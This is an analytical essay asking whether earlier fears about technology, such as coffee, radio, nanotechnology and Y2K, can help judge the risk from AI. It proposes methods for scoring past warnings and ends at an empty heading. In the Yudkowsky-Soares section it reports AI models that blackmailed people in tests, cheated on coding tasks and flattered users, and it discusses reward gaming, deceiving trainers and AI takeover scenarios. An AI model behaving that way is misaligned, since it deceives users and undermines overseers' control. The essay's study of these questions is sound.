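In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) summarises and quotes at length. Andreessen wrote that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, in which people convince one another that it will destroy the world, society or both. His examples include electric lighting, cars and radio. He treated the fear of AI as the latest such panic.

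Taken literally, Andreessen's claim that every important technology causes a panic implies that dangerous technologies cause panics no more often than harmless ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the alarm over AI would be no reason to think AI either dangerous or safe. Andreessen partly accepts this. In a passage that the blog post *a16z* (2023) reproduces, he grants that many new technologies have had bad results, and that a panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". But he also calls moral panics irrational by nature, so applying the term to AI assumes that the fear is exaggerated, which the historical examples were supposed to show.

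Cars are an odd choice for his list, because whether they count as a false alarm depends on which warning the compiler scores. Anyone who warned in 1900 that cars would destroy society was wrong, but a warning that they would kill on a huge scale was right, since road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide.

Andreessen rejects warnings of extinction mainly on the grounds that AI is code that people own and control, that it is not alive and has no goals, and that it is no more likely to decide to kill anyone than a toaster is. This argument does not depend on whether people once worried about radio, but he still uses the historical argument too. In a June 2026 conversation, Malice and Andreessen (2026) again discussed a recurring pattern of technological disruption.

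### Where the clippings come from

Andreessen credits Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper clippings curated by the writer Louis Anslow, with making the pattern "vividly clear". The project documents technophobia and moral panics on the premise that revisiting old fears is the best antidote to new ones. Readers are invited to contribute clippings, and the project's supporters want to defend technological progress. Its articles cover a forgotten backlash against the Walkman and a campaign against artificial ice.

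Readers would have little reason to send a 1920s clipping about the dangers of leaded petrol to an archive of technophobia, because nobody now calls that fear a panic. Leaving out such warnings suits the archive's purpose, but it makes the archive a poor guide to how often people have been wrong to fear a technology.

In an endorsement that Pessimists Archive displays, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wondered whether today's statements about extinction from AI would appear on the site once the alarm dies down. But alarm can die down because people get used to AI, even if the danger remains. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how people who had been discussing the end of the world began using AI for work and to plan children's birthday parties.

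*We've Been Here Before* (Komninou, 2026) uses several of the archive's clippings to put worries about AI in perspective, including one from 1926 in which a professor deplores radio and jazz. Some of the archive's material concerns serious thinkers, including Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, whom Komninou also discusses. In 1949 Wiener warned that machines would do what people asked of them and not what people ought to have asked. Arthur Samuel of IBM later replied that "a machine is not a genie". Wiener's worry is now a standard problem in AI research, so it is hardly a clear false alarm, even though the archive's newsletter presents him as the original AI doomer.

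### A report on tech panics

*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023), published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describes a four-stage cycle of fear about new technologies. At first, few people know about the technology. Then alarm spreads among campaigners, politicians and journalists. The fears fade as the public tries the technology, and finally everyone moves on. In May 2023, Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage and advised governments not to pass laws aimed at it until the fourth.

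Grady and Castro chose printed books, recorded sound and film as their cases because these, like generative AI, made creative work cheaper and more widely available. Their examples include a newspaper that blamed sentimental novels for a 16-year-old girl's suicide in 1897 and a Heidelberg physician who blamed jazz for tooth decay in 1927.

They at least explain why they chose these technologies, but they leave out anything that could kill large numbers of people, such as thalidomide. The three cases are a reasonable reference class for the fear that AI will degrade art or spoil students' essays, but they provide very little evidence about whether it will help someone build a weapon or escape human control.

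Even some of the fears that Grady and Castro dismiss were partly right. By 1942, talking pictures had put most cinema musicians out of work. Grady and Castro say it was clear by then that musicians' fears for their jobs were unfounded, because recordings had not replaced live shows. The American musicians' union banned its members from recording that year and gave up the ban in return for royalties, so it may have averted some of the harm. Grady and Castro also write that society and markets "often adapted to mitigate risks". If adaptation explains why so many fears did not come true, these cases are a weak argument for delaying adaptation until the fear has passed.

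Grady and Castro also cite *Wired*, which in 2000 published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. The magazine ran a calmer sequel in 2008. They use this as an example of people later ridiculing an alarm they had raised, but a different writer, Lucas Graves, wrote the sequel.

One fear that Grady and Castro put down to panic looks more serious now. In March 2023 The Brussels Times reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after exchanges with a chatbot. Grady and Castro objected that the report implied a causal link and compared it with Victorian headlines about novels, but that resemblance is not evidence about chatbots. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in August 2025, a Californian couple alleged that ChatGPT had helped their 16-year-old son plan his suicide. The allegation alone does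 not prove that it did.

Someone who studies only fears that faded will always find a cycle that ends with the fear fading. Starting from disasters gives a different sequence. One writer on AI governance has proposed studying cases, including thalidomide and chemical weapons, in which a technology appears, people dismiss the warnings, a damaging event changes their minds, and governments respond. Each sequence fits the cases it came from, but neither helps predict which one a new technology will follow.

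### Do people overestimate new dangers?

Sceptics use their examples to argue that people tend to overestimate the threat from new technology. This general claim should be properly tested, because if it is true, everyone should discount the fear of AI accordingly. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued along these lines in a public debate in 2023, citing Socrates' objection to writing, the Catholic Church's objection to printing, and a belief that passengers would be unable to breathe on a train moving at 50 kilometres an hour.

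One critic replied that all these technologies turned out to be safe. Technologies that proved dangerous are left off such lists because nobody remembers the warnings about them as a panic. People who thought airships too dangerous for mass transport were right, as were those who suspected certain food additives of causing cancer. The critic concludes that LeCun assumes what he sets out to prove by grouping AI with technologies already known to be safe. This conclusion goes a little too far, since people may well overestimate new dangers even if LeCun's examples can't show it. But Mazur's collection of health alarms gives LeCun little support, since most of those alarms were sound.

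Even a complete list of false alarms would not prove that people overestimated the risks. Suppose engineers warn of 100 hazards, give each a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and ten of them do. Ninety of the warnings look like false alarms, yet the engineers judged the risk correctly. Finding an error would require knowing how confident the people giving the warnings were, and newspaper clippings seldom include that information.

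There may also be a bias in the other direction. People ignore some problems because they are frightening to think about or expensive to fix, as Scott Alexander points out in an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Correcting for either bias requires knowing which is stronger, and that again requires a count.

### Coffee and nuclear energy

Alexander's 2024 essay is mainly about an argument someone made on Twitter that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and coffee proved safe. Alexander compared this to saying that AI must be a fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

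Alexander then asked himself whether he ever reasoned the same way, and remembered a story he had liked from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Less than 24 hours later, Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell uses the story to caution people who are sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. Alexander admits that it has the same form as the coffee argument, since it moves from one mistaken judgement to a conclusion about AI.

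He tries several defences that would work for either example. One is that people might learn humility from a single case, but a single case refutes only those who claim complete certainty, and few do. Someone who expects to lose the lottery need not become less confident after hearing that someone else won.

An example might also work by reminding people of similar cases. The coffee story may remind them of other needless panics, over marijuana or video games, and Rutherford of other experts who wrongly called something impossible. But people can also remember plenty of opposite cases. The public worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, and experts were right to reject perpetual motion machines. Alexander says that using such memories properly would require showing that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, a task he places somewhere between never done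 and impossible in principle. Mazur had already made a rough attempt for health alarms, so it isn't impossible, but nobody has done it for new technologies in general.

The last defence is that each example is one small piece of evidence among many. Alexander thinks an example's value as evidence depends on how the speaker found it. One from an unbiased survey would be worth a little, but one the speaker went looking for is worth almost nothing.

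The coffee argument is meant to show that AI will be safe, while Russell needs to show only that confident experts can be wrong. His point is a fair caution against a flat statement like Andreessen's, that AI has no goals and so will never turn on anyone, but it does not show that Andreessen is mistaken.

Rutherford's error shows that an expert who rules something out may have ruled out only the known ways of doing it. He was right about the methods physicists were then using, which consumed more energy than they released, but Szilárd thought of a different one, in which each neutron would set free more neutrons.

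### Rereading the old fears

Alexander adds in a footnote that the fear of coffee had some basis. Kings and queens worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and he says that meetings there did contribute to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution. The blogger algon33 extends this into a general reply in *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), arguing that people were correct when they warned that machines would take textile workers' jobs and that books would weaken the memory. Later generations thought the benefits were greater, and they no longer miss what was lost, such as the ability to recite long poems.

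The textile workers are a solid example. Others are much weaker, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, for which the post gives no evidence. The post also concedes that people who gave warnings got many details wrong. For example, they predicted that coffee houses would destroy society, when they could have predicted only that coffee houses would attract rebels. A compiler can make them look wise by scoring the modest version or silly by scoring the extreme one.

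One reader replied with a list of failed predictions, including some Christians' prediction that the Rapture would arrive the month before and the claim that Dungeons & Dragons would turn its players into Satanists. The reader argued that picking out successes or failures is a poor way to judge the next prediction, and that anyone who wants to refute the idea that people overestimate new threats must collect unbiased data. Another commenter defended the post as a fair answer to the vague impression that doomsayers are always wrong, which also lacks careful data. That defence is reasonable, but it shows only that doomsayers are sometimes right. A different comment questioned the reference class, because the post's examples are predictions of social and moral decline, which differ in kind from a prediction that everyone will die.

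Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares predict that everyone will die, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument is mostly theoretical, but they also draw on real disasters. They use Chernobyl to show how an engineered system can get out of control faster than its operators can react, and leaded petrol to show how an industry can persuade itself that a poison is safe. The book includes both cases because they ended badly, so they illustrate how such failures happen but not how often.

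*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) answers the book with opposite examples. Engineers made cars, planes and electricity much safer by building successive versions, testing them in the real world and fixing what went wrong. But those are all technologies that people kept. People gave up leaded petrol and hydrogen airships, which nobody found a way to make safe enough.

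Barnett and colleagues have better evidence from AI itself, since developers used this kind of trial and error to make language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that trial and error will stop working once an AI is strong enough to win a conflict with humanity, because the first serious failure will be the last. The underlying disagreement, which the examples of cars and Chernobyl can't settle, is about how long AI will be strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI is like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't conquer the world. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to captive dragons, which would roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grew.

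### The search for failed AI predictions

Sceptics also say that people worried about AI have already raised false alarms. In December 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose told a panel that AI safety advocates had a problem with crying wolf, because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. A writer who shares the advocates' concerns searched for the predictions that had failed.

The writer first checked five published versions of the accusation and found that none cited a failed prediction. Some treated a call for regulation as a forecast. The best-known warnings of 2023 were an open letter asking for a six-month pause, a short expert statement on extinction risk, and an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*. None gave a date for a catastrophe. The writer then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI disaster that had since proved false, and received none.

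People did offer some examples that came close to being failed forecasts. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, put models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a class that could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit. The writer considered the threshold a mistake but did not count it as a failed forecast. The protest group StopAI reportedly claimed that any model above 10²³ operations risked sudden extinction, and later removed the claim from its website. The writer could not confirm this but found it believable, and asked critics not to judge a movement by its fringe. Others mentioned GPT-2, but OpenAI delayed its release in 2019 because of worries about misinformation and similar misuse, which had little to do with extinction.

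The writer admitted that nobody can prove a negative this way. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably agreed with the person making it. A bigger problem is that a prediction counted as a failure only if it was specific and its date had passed, and Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give dates. If most people who warn about AI do the same, a search like this will find hardly any failures, whether or not their warnings are sound.

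Someone who wants safeguards against a 5 per cent risk from a single model is taking a precaution, not predicting a disaster. But many such estimates can be tested together. If a group put the risk at 5 per cent for each of 100 models, and the risks were independent, the chance of seeing no disaster would be about 0.6 per cent. A hundred harmless releases would then be strong evidence that the group's estimates were too high.

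Replies to the essay show how hard the scoring would be. A researcher complained that an anonymous campaigning account had made an experiment on an AI model sound like a real-world escape attempt. Another reader thought the account's post was a fair summary. Somebody then offered to fact-check one of the account's posts, picked at random so that neither side could choose it, and to let people bet on the verdict beforehand, though one post is a tiny sample.

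The table gives some predictions about AI whose dates have arrived or can be stated.

| Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Yudkowsky (1996): superhuman machine intelligence** | 2021 | Failed |
| **Various experts and news outlets: deepfakes cause chaos in elections** | 2024 | No chaos in 2024 |
| **Harari and Harris (2023): people might no longer run the US presidential race** | 2028 | Unresolved |
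| **Geoffrey Hinton (2023): AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years** | 2028 to 2043 | Unresolved |

Grady and Castro cite the first of these against Yudkowsky and describe it as a prediction of the end of humanity. The forecast failed, but he made it as a teenager who was looking forward to the event, so it counts against his ability to predict dates rather than his later warnings of harm.

Deepfakes are realistic fake video or audio. In a July 2024 opinion piece for The Daily Beast, Anslow called their effect on elections an anticlimax, although the headline ended with "Yet". Deepfakes did not throw that November's US election into chaos either. The warning that they would was wrong about 2024, but it could still prove right about a later election.

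Forecasts of AI's capabilities and of companies' spending on it have gone better. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) praises the forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 for 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 report predicted progress that seemed wildly fast to many readers, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and in April Matthews put the likely figure at $650 billion to $700 billion. Matthews was defending these forecasters and did not sample them at random. Their record is a much stronger reason to listen to them about the pace of AI than to accept anyone's view of where it leads.

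The writer who searched for failed predictions thinks it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years, or by about 2035.

### Nanotechnology

On the same panel as Roose, the investor Sarah Guo said people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. The writer looked for evidence and found much smaller fears. Victorian doctors thought railway travel could drive passengers mad. New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires, with good reason, after one killed a lineman in public in 1889. A man did sue in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it made a black hole that swallowed the Earth, but physicists agreed it was safe. The writer concluded that AI is different because so many of its experts are worried.

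That search missed at least two cases in which technically trained people took extinction seriously. In one, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found that it could not. A commenter raised the other case in a separate discussion, and it is much closer to AI.

In the early 2000s some engineers and futurists feared molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that would build things atom by atom. In the worst scenario, called grey goo, self-copying machines would consume everything around them. In about 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology warned of an arms race and of misuse by rogue groups. It expected the technology within ten years and wanted a single international body to control its development.

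Some of the same people also appear in both the nanotechnology and AI debates. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected dangerous nanotechnology by 2010. Eric Drexler, who first popularised the idea of nanotechnology, now writes about AI. Another commenter thought it unfair to lump the two men together. Drexler doubts that the first highly intelligent AIs will be agents with their own goals, and thinks the fear of an AI takeover is overrated.

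No one built the machines, because the physics and engineering proved far too difficult. Governments did not impose the proposed controls, so precautions can't explain why no disaster happened, and the warnings that gave dates were false alarms. The claim that such machines would be dangerous if built remains untested.

The nanotechnology warnings are probably the sceptics' best precedent, and a much better one than coffee. People with a technical argument expected a catastrophe from a technology that did not yet exist, called for international control, and were wrong. But this is a single case, chosen for its resemblance to AI, and it fits less well than it once did. The nanotechnology warnings failed at the first step, which was building the machines. AI progress has matched some bold forecasts at that step, so a sceptic now has to expect the argument to fail later, at the step from great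 ability to the loss of human control.

### Can a prediction of doom fail?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs with AI, and they open their essay by noting that critics accuse them of destroying the world. They mainly object that nothing could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They say millions of people use AI every day in situations its training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues say that by this logic a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

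In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list existing AI models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users and encouraged delusions. They argue that one would expect this behaviour if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all recognisably human failings.

For both sides, if bad behaviour would support a theory, its absence must count against that theory to some extent. Suppose the alien-drives theory gives a 90 per cent chance that tests will turn up blackmail or cheating, and the rival theory gives 60 per cent. Finding such behaviour favours the first theory by 1.5 to 1, and finding none would have favoured the second by 4 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't count misbehaviour as support while treating good behaviour as irrelevant. Their critics would need to say how much blackmail they had expected before anyone ran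 the tests. Neither side published such figures in advance, so each can now fit the results to its own view.

Several readers defended the book's argument. One said that people can predict some dangers by reasoning about very capable systems, even though weaker systems would not show them. For instance, a model can't deceive its trainers until it can work out how. This argument is coherent, and it means that today's good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. It also means that little of what people have seen so far supports the theory. Another reader thought that Barnett and colleagues had attacked a detail the argument doesn't need. The AI's preferences don't have to be alien, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous.

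Another reply disputed whether Yudkowsky's institute deserves credit for predicting that AI systems would exploit badly chosen goals, as they now do. In 1998, before the institute existed, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Wiener had described the general problem half a century earlier. The prediction was right, but it was common knowledge in the field, so it is weak evidence that Yudkowsky is an unusually good forecaster.

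The charge of unfalsifiability is too strong if it means that no observation could refute the book's title. The title would be false if someone built a superintelligence and everybody survived. But the theory sets no date, and if it is correct, no one will be left to confirm it. Claims with dates, such as Hinton's, can be proved wrong much sooner.

### A dataset that nobody has built

After Grady and Castro's report appeared, a forum contributor who was tired of hearing such comparisons proposed a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. The contributor had asked several people in AI safety, and none knew of an existing one. The contributor suggested spending up to $20,000 on researchers, who would finish it in about two months.

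For each case, the dataset would record whether the people giving the warning were also building the technology, how rigorous their argument was, and whether their claim could have survived scrutiny at the time. A researcher could often use employment records and signed statements to establish whether they were building the technology. It is much harder to judge fairly whether the claim could have survived scrutiny, because anyone who codes the case will usually know how it ended.

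The contributor also expected a particular answer. They contrasted baseless fears of electricity with the case for AI risk, which they said stands up well to scrutiny, and suggested variables on which AI would stand out. A sceptic would want to add others, such as whether the people raising the alarm gained money or attention from it, as Grady and Castro allege, and whether they had raised false alarms before.

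As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have built a dataset that samples fears of new technology in general. Mazur scored health alarms, Hansen and Tickner audited accusations of overreaction, and AI Impacts looked for cases of early action against distant threats.

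## What a fair comparison requires

The United States has a kind of record for tornado warnings that nobody has built for fears of new technology. The National Weather Service compares its warnings with the tornadoes later confirmed, and sorts the results into hits, misses, false alarms and all-clears. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that the share of confirmed tornadoes forewarned is about 70 per cent, but the share of warnings borne out is only about 25 per cent, because about three in four are false alarms. A reporter who visits only wrecked towns may therefore think better of the forecasters than a family that has sheltered from three tornadoes that never came.

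The record of tornado warnings is possible because each warning names an area and a period, so people soon know whether it was right. Warnings about technology are vaguer and can take decades to settle. To compile a comparable record, researchers would need rules that make these warnings precise enough to judge, and each rule has a drawback.

### Choosing the cases

Suppose a team wants to know how often people have been right when they warned that a new technology would kill or injure many people. It first needs a sampling frame, such as every article from 1950 to 2000 in six named newspapers and four named scientific journals that contains any of a fixed set of phrases. The team publishes the frame before it opens the archive and draws articles at random. The order matters because anyone who knows the history of DDT or thalidomide could bias the result by moving the start date or swapping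 one newspaper for another. Stopping at 2000 leaves 25 years for the outcomes to appear.

A random sample from an archive cannot correct for what the archive left out. Editors prefer alarming claims, and private memos are missing, as they were from Lawless's collection. The team can limit its conclusion to published warnings and compare sources to check how much this selection matters. If warnings in the journals came true twice as often as those in the newspapers, neither rate can be assumed to hold for private memos.

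### Deciding what counts as one warning

Each article then has to contain a warning that states a harm, its size and a deadline, so that someone could score it. "This additive will cause thousands of cancers within 20 years" qualifies, while "Automation will ruin society" is too vague to score.

People can mean different things even by a simple term like "false alarm". The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the named area during the named period. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked Americans who had recently been under a tornado warning to define a false alarm. More than 80 per cent described a predicted event that did not happen, but others meant a siren test or a malfunction, and 2.3 per cent said there was no such thing as a false alarm. Most people in the largest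 group also commented, without prompting, on whether the forecaster had been justified, which is not part of the official definition. Readers would probably disagree more about whether a 1965 essay on the dangers of computers was a false alarm.

The team also needs a rule for repeated warnings. Forty articles reporting one scientist's claim should count as one warning, or the most publicized scares will dominate the results.

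Requiring warnings to include a deadline could bias the sample against careful people, because a scientist who does not know when a danger will arrive may decline to give a date, while a self-publicist will name a year. The sample could therefore make people who give warnings look worse than they are. One solution is to keep undated warnings in a separate group and check them at fixed intervals, such as 10, 25 and 50 years. The team should also record any probability the author gave, so that nobody scores a cautious estimate as a firm prediction.

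### Recording the source and judging the evidence

For each warning, the team records the author's occupation, any work on the technology, any financial interest, and whether the evidence was a measured harm, an experiment, a theory or an analogy. Researchers can then look for features that separate true warnings from false ones, as Mazur did with 31 cases.

Recording many features makes it easy to find patterns that are not there. If a team tests 20 irrelevant and independent features at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance that at least one will seem to matter is 64 per cent. The team should therefore name a few features in advance, or look for patterns in half of the cases and test them on the other half.

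An assistant then removes names, dates and anything written after the warning, so that coders can rate how good the evidence was without knowing how the case ended. Several coders rate each warning separately before comparing notes, much as three coders did with the definitions that Trainor and colleagues collected. Other people score the outcomes without seeing the quality ratings, so those ratings can't sway them in favor of a well-argued warning.

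Most coders will recognise a famous case, such as a warning that a pesticide is killing songbirds, whatever the assistant deletes. Leaving out such cases would remove many of the most important ones, but keeping them lets coders' knowledge of the outcome influence their judgments. The team could ask coders which cases they recognised and publish the results with and without those cases.

### Scoring the year 2000 problem

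A warning that states a harm and a deadline is usually easy to score if the harm has occurred or the deadline has not passed. If the deadline has passed without the harm, it is much harder to tell whether the warning was a false alarm or the harm was prevented, as with the year 2000 problem (Y2K).

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. By rough estimates, governments and companies worldwide spent $300 billion to $500 billion checking and rewriting code in the 1990s. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

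The case that the repairs prevented serious harm rests mainly on tests. Martyn Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on Y2K, describes many of them in a lecture, *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017). When Chrysler set the clocks at one car plant to December 31, 1999, the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish utility did the same with a nuclear reactor's computers, which shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier missiles from firing at enemy aircraft.

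One incident came close to a controlled experiment. At the end of 1996, a leap year, software that could not handle a 366th day shut down an aluminium plant and damaged its equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard the news in time and overrode the system by hand. The fault was different from the two-digit year problem, but the incident is the best kind of evidence for an averted harm because the two plants differed mainly in whether anyone had warned their staff.

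Most tests show only that a fault existed, not how much damage it would have done. Kraft tested 832 controllers in its food factories and found that 83 used dates and about three had a problem with the year 2000. Believers in the danger and sceptics can both cite this result, because few controllers were faulty but a single bad one could force Kraft to destroy a batch of food.

In *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), the economist John Quiggin looks at places that had done little to prepare. He notes that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and that Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. A British campaign group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. None of these countries suffered serious failures, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had not prepared. He also points out that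 many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999 without any reported failure of a critical system. He concludes that most of the money was wasted, and that it would have been enough to repair the most critical systems and fix the others if they failed.

Defenders of the repairs have tried to explain why unprepared places had so little trouble. Newsday argued that many of these countries relied less on computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, and adds that countries with older computers should have had more trouble, because old code was the source of the problem. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* gives a better explanation, that suppliers distributed corrected software worldwide and so protected customers who had done nothing. Thomas adds that new tools cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies, which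 let late starters catch up. Quiggin replies that Australia could also have waited for others to do the work, which is a fair criticism of Australia, though somebody still had to write the corrections.

In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier (2000) compares Y2K spending to fire insurance and calls the firms that did nothing lucky. Luck could explain how one firm escaped, but it is a poor explanation for why most of the unprepared businesses among America's 23 million small businesses seem to have had no problems or only ones they could fix quickly.

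Italy is also a weaker comparison than Quiggin suggests. Thomas reproduces estimates that Italy spent $2.5 billion on the problem in 1999, or about $97 for each telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. If these figures are roughly right, Italy spent about half as much per line as the United States. Its quiet new year would then suggest that the second half of the American spending achieved little, but it would not show whether the first half did.

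Thomas and Quiggin had both taken a side before the outcome was known. Thomas had sold repairs, and Quiggin had published an article in September 1999 headed "Y2K bug may never bite". Governments could have settled much of the argument by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and counting the failures. Instead, Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, then produced a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits. In his later blog post *Y2K*, Quiggin describes programmers in large organisations who fixed plenty of bugs, but says that hardly any peer-reviewed research had evaluated the problem.

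Much of the difficulty disappears if researchers score Y2K as several warnings.

| Warning | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Business software will get dates wrong** | Tests found thousands of faults. Some got through, and one gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. | True in part, otherwise averted |
| **Chips in lifts, vehicles and machinery will fail in large numbers** | Some failed tests, but little went wrong where nobody had checked them. | Mostly a false alarm |
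| **Failures will spread from firm to firm and wreck the economy** | They did not spread. The largest firms had repaired their systems, but firms also depended on one another less than experts had feared. | Unresolved |
| **Civilisation will collapse** | Nothing close to this happened, even in countries that did little. | False alarm |

Splitting the case this way also answers Ikani's complaint that scoring warnings only as successes or failures overlooks those that led people to reduce a harm without preventing all of it. But it gives the scorer more freedom, since one scare can be split into one true warning and three false ones, or three true and one false. The team should therefore write its rule for splitting cases in advance and give each original warning the same total weight.

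A fair comparison should also give a range. Suppose that, of 100 warnings, 30 came true, 45 were false alarms, 15 could be either averted harms or false alarms, and 10 are not yet due. If all 15 disputed cases were false alarms, 33 per cent of the 90 warnings that are due were sound. If all 15 were averted harms, 50 per cent were. A compiler who reports only one of these figures takes a side on every disputed case, including Y2K, without telling the reader.

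People who worry about AI have already claimed Y2K as a success. The forum post *Y2K successful practice for AI alignment* expresses hope that preventing an AI disaster will go more like Y2K than COVID-19, though it also describes the view that Y2K never posed much of a threat.

### How many cases are enough

Mazur judged 18 of 31 health alarms valid, or 58 per cent. If the 31 were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent interval for the true share would run from about 41 to 74 per cent. The data are therefore consistent with anything from most health alarms being false to nearly three-quarters being valid. The actual uncertainty is larger because Lawless did not choose his cases at random.

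| Warnings scored | Share found valid | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **31** | 58% | 41% to 74% |
| **100** | 58% | 48% to 67% |
| **400** | 58% | 53% to 63% |

Researchers need about four times as many cases to make the confidence interval half as wide. Comparing two kinds of warning requires even more cases. If 70 per cent of scientists' warnings and 50 per cent of campaigners' warnings come true, a study would need about 93 warnings from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

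Very small samples often give extreme results. Lim and colleagues calculated the share of tornado warnings that proved false (the false alarm ratio) for counties in the south-eastern United States over five years. The ratio averaged about 88 per cent across the people they surveyed, but about 30 per cent of them lived in counties where every warning had been false. Some of these counties may have had only a handful of warnings. If the long-run ratio is 88 per cent and a county has had five warnings, the chance that all five were false is 53 per cent. Similarly, the sixth prediction about a technology may have a fair chance of coming true even if the first five failed.

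### Which past cases resemble AI?

Even with a large and well-scored collection, the answer depends on which cases someone compares with a new warning. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The probability of an event can depend on how we classify it, and several classifications may be reasonable. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to a high-risk group as a smoker and a low-risk group as a runner. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief.

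A warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that the technology could wipe out humanity belongs to at least three classes.

| Reference class | What it would contain | What a count could show |
|---|---|---|
| **All fears of new technology** | Novels, radio, electricity, leaded petrol, thalidomide, nuclear weapons | Almost any share, depending on how many moral fears the compiler includes |
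| **Warnings from people who built the technology** | Szilárd on nuclear weapons, Fleming on resistance to penicillin, Doudna on gene editing | Several successes, but very few cases |
| **Claims that humanity will die out** | Preachers' dates for the end of the world, black holes from a particle accelerator, grey goo | No successes, because nobody would survive to count one |

The first class is large, but most of its members have little in common with Hinton's warning. Fears about jazz could outnumber fears about poisons only because newspapers printed more of them. The second class is closer to the AI case and makes the warning look much stronger. But it is so small that one doubtful member could change the result, and people remember Szilárd and Fleming partly because they were right. A fair version would also include inventors whose warnings came to nothing, who are harder to find. The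 third class matches the size of the predicted harm, but it groups physicists with preachers. A sceptic will tend to choose the first or third class and a worried person the second, and each can defend the choice honestly.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that no reference class fits extinction risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they consider classes that forecasters have tried, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. They say that none of them helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They do accept estimates of asteroid risk, because these can be based on smaller impacts and physics.

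Asking good forecasters does not solve the problem either. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median for forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past records cannot show which group is right. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical but never goes below 1 per cent. The better forecaster would have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score only after about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score. Even a long and excellent record therefore cannot show whether a forecaster who says 1 per cent should have said one in a million.

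If no reference class fits, people have to judge the argument for danger directly, by asking whether its premises are true and whether the conclusion follows. That is sensible, but the record of past arguments is still relevant. The people who feared molecular nanotechnology also had a technical argument that persuaded some capable readers, and they were wrong about when the technology would arrive. Anyone convinced by an argument for catastrophe has to ask how often such arguments have convinced people before, which again requires a reference class.

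One compromise is to divide the argument into steps and use history where it helps. Past forecasts of AI progress are a reasonable guide to whether developers will reach a given level of ability on time. Records of product recalls could show how often dangerous faults get past safety tests. No good reference class exists for whether people could control a system much more capable than they are, so that step depends mainly on theory and on experiments with existing AI.

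### When a warning that is probably wrong is worth acting on

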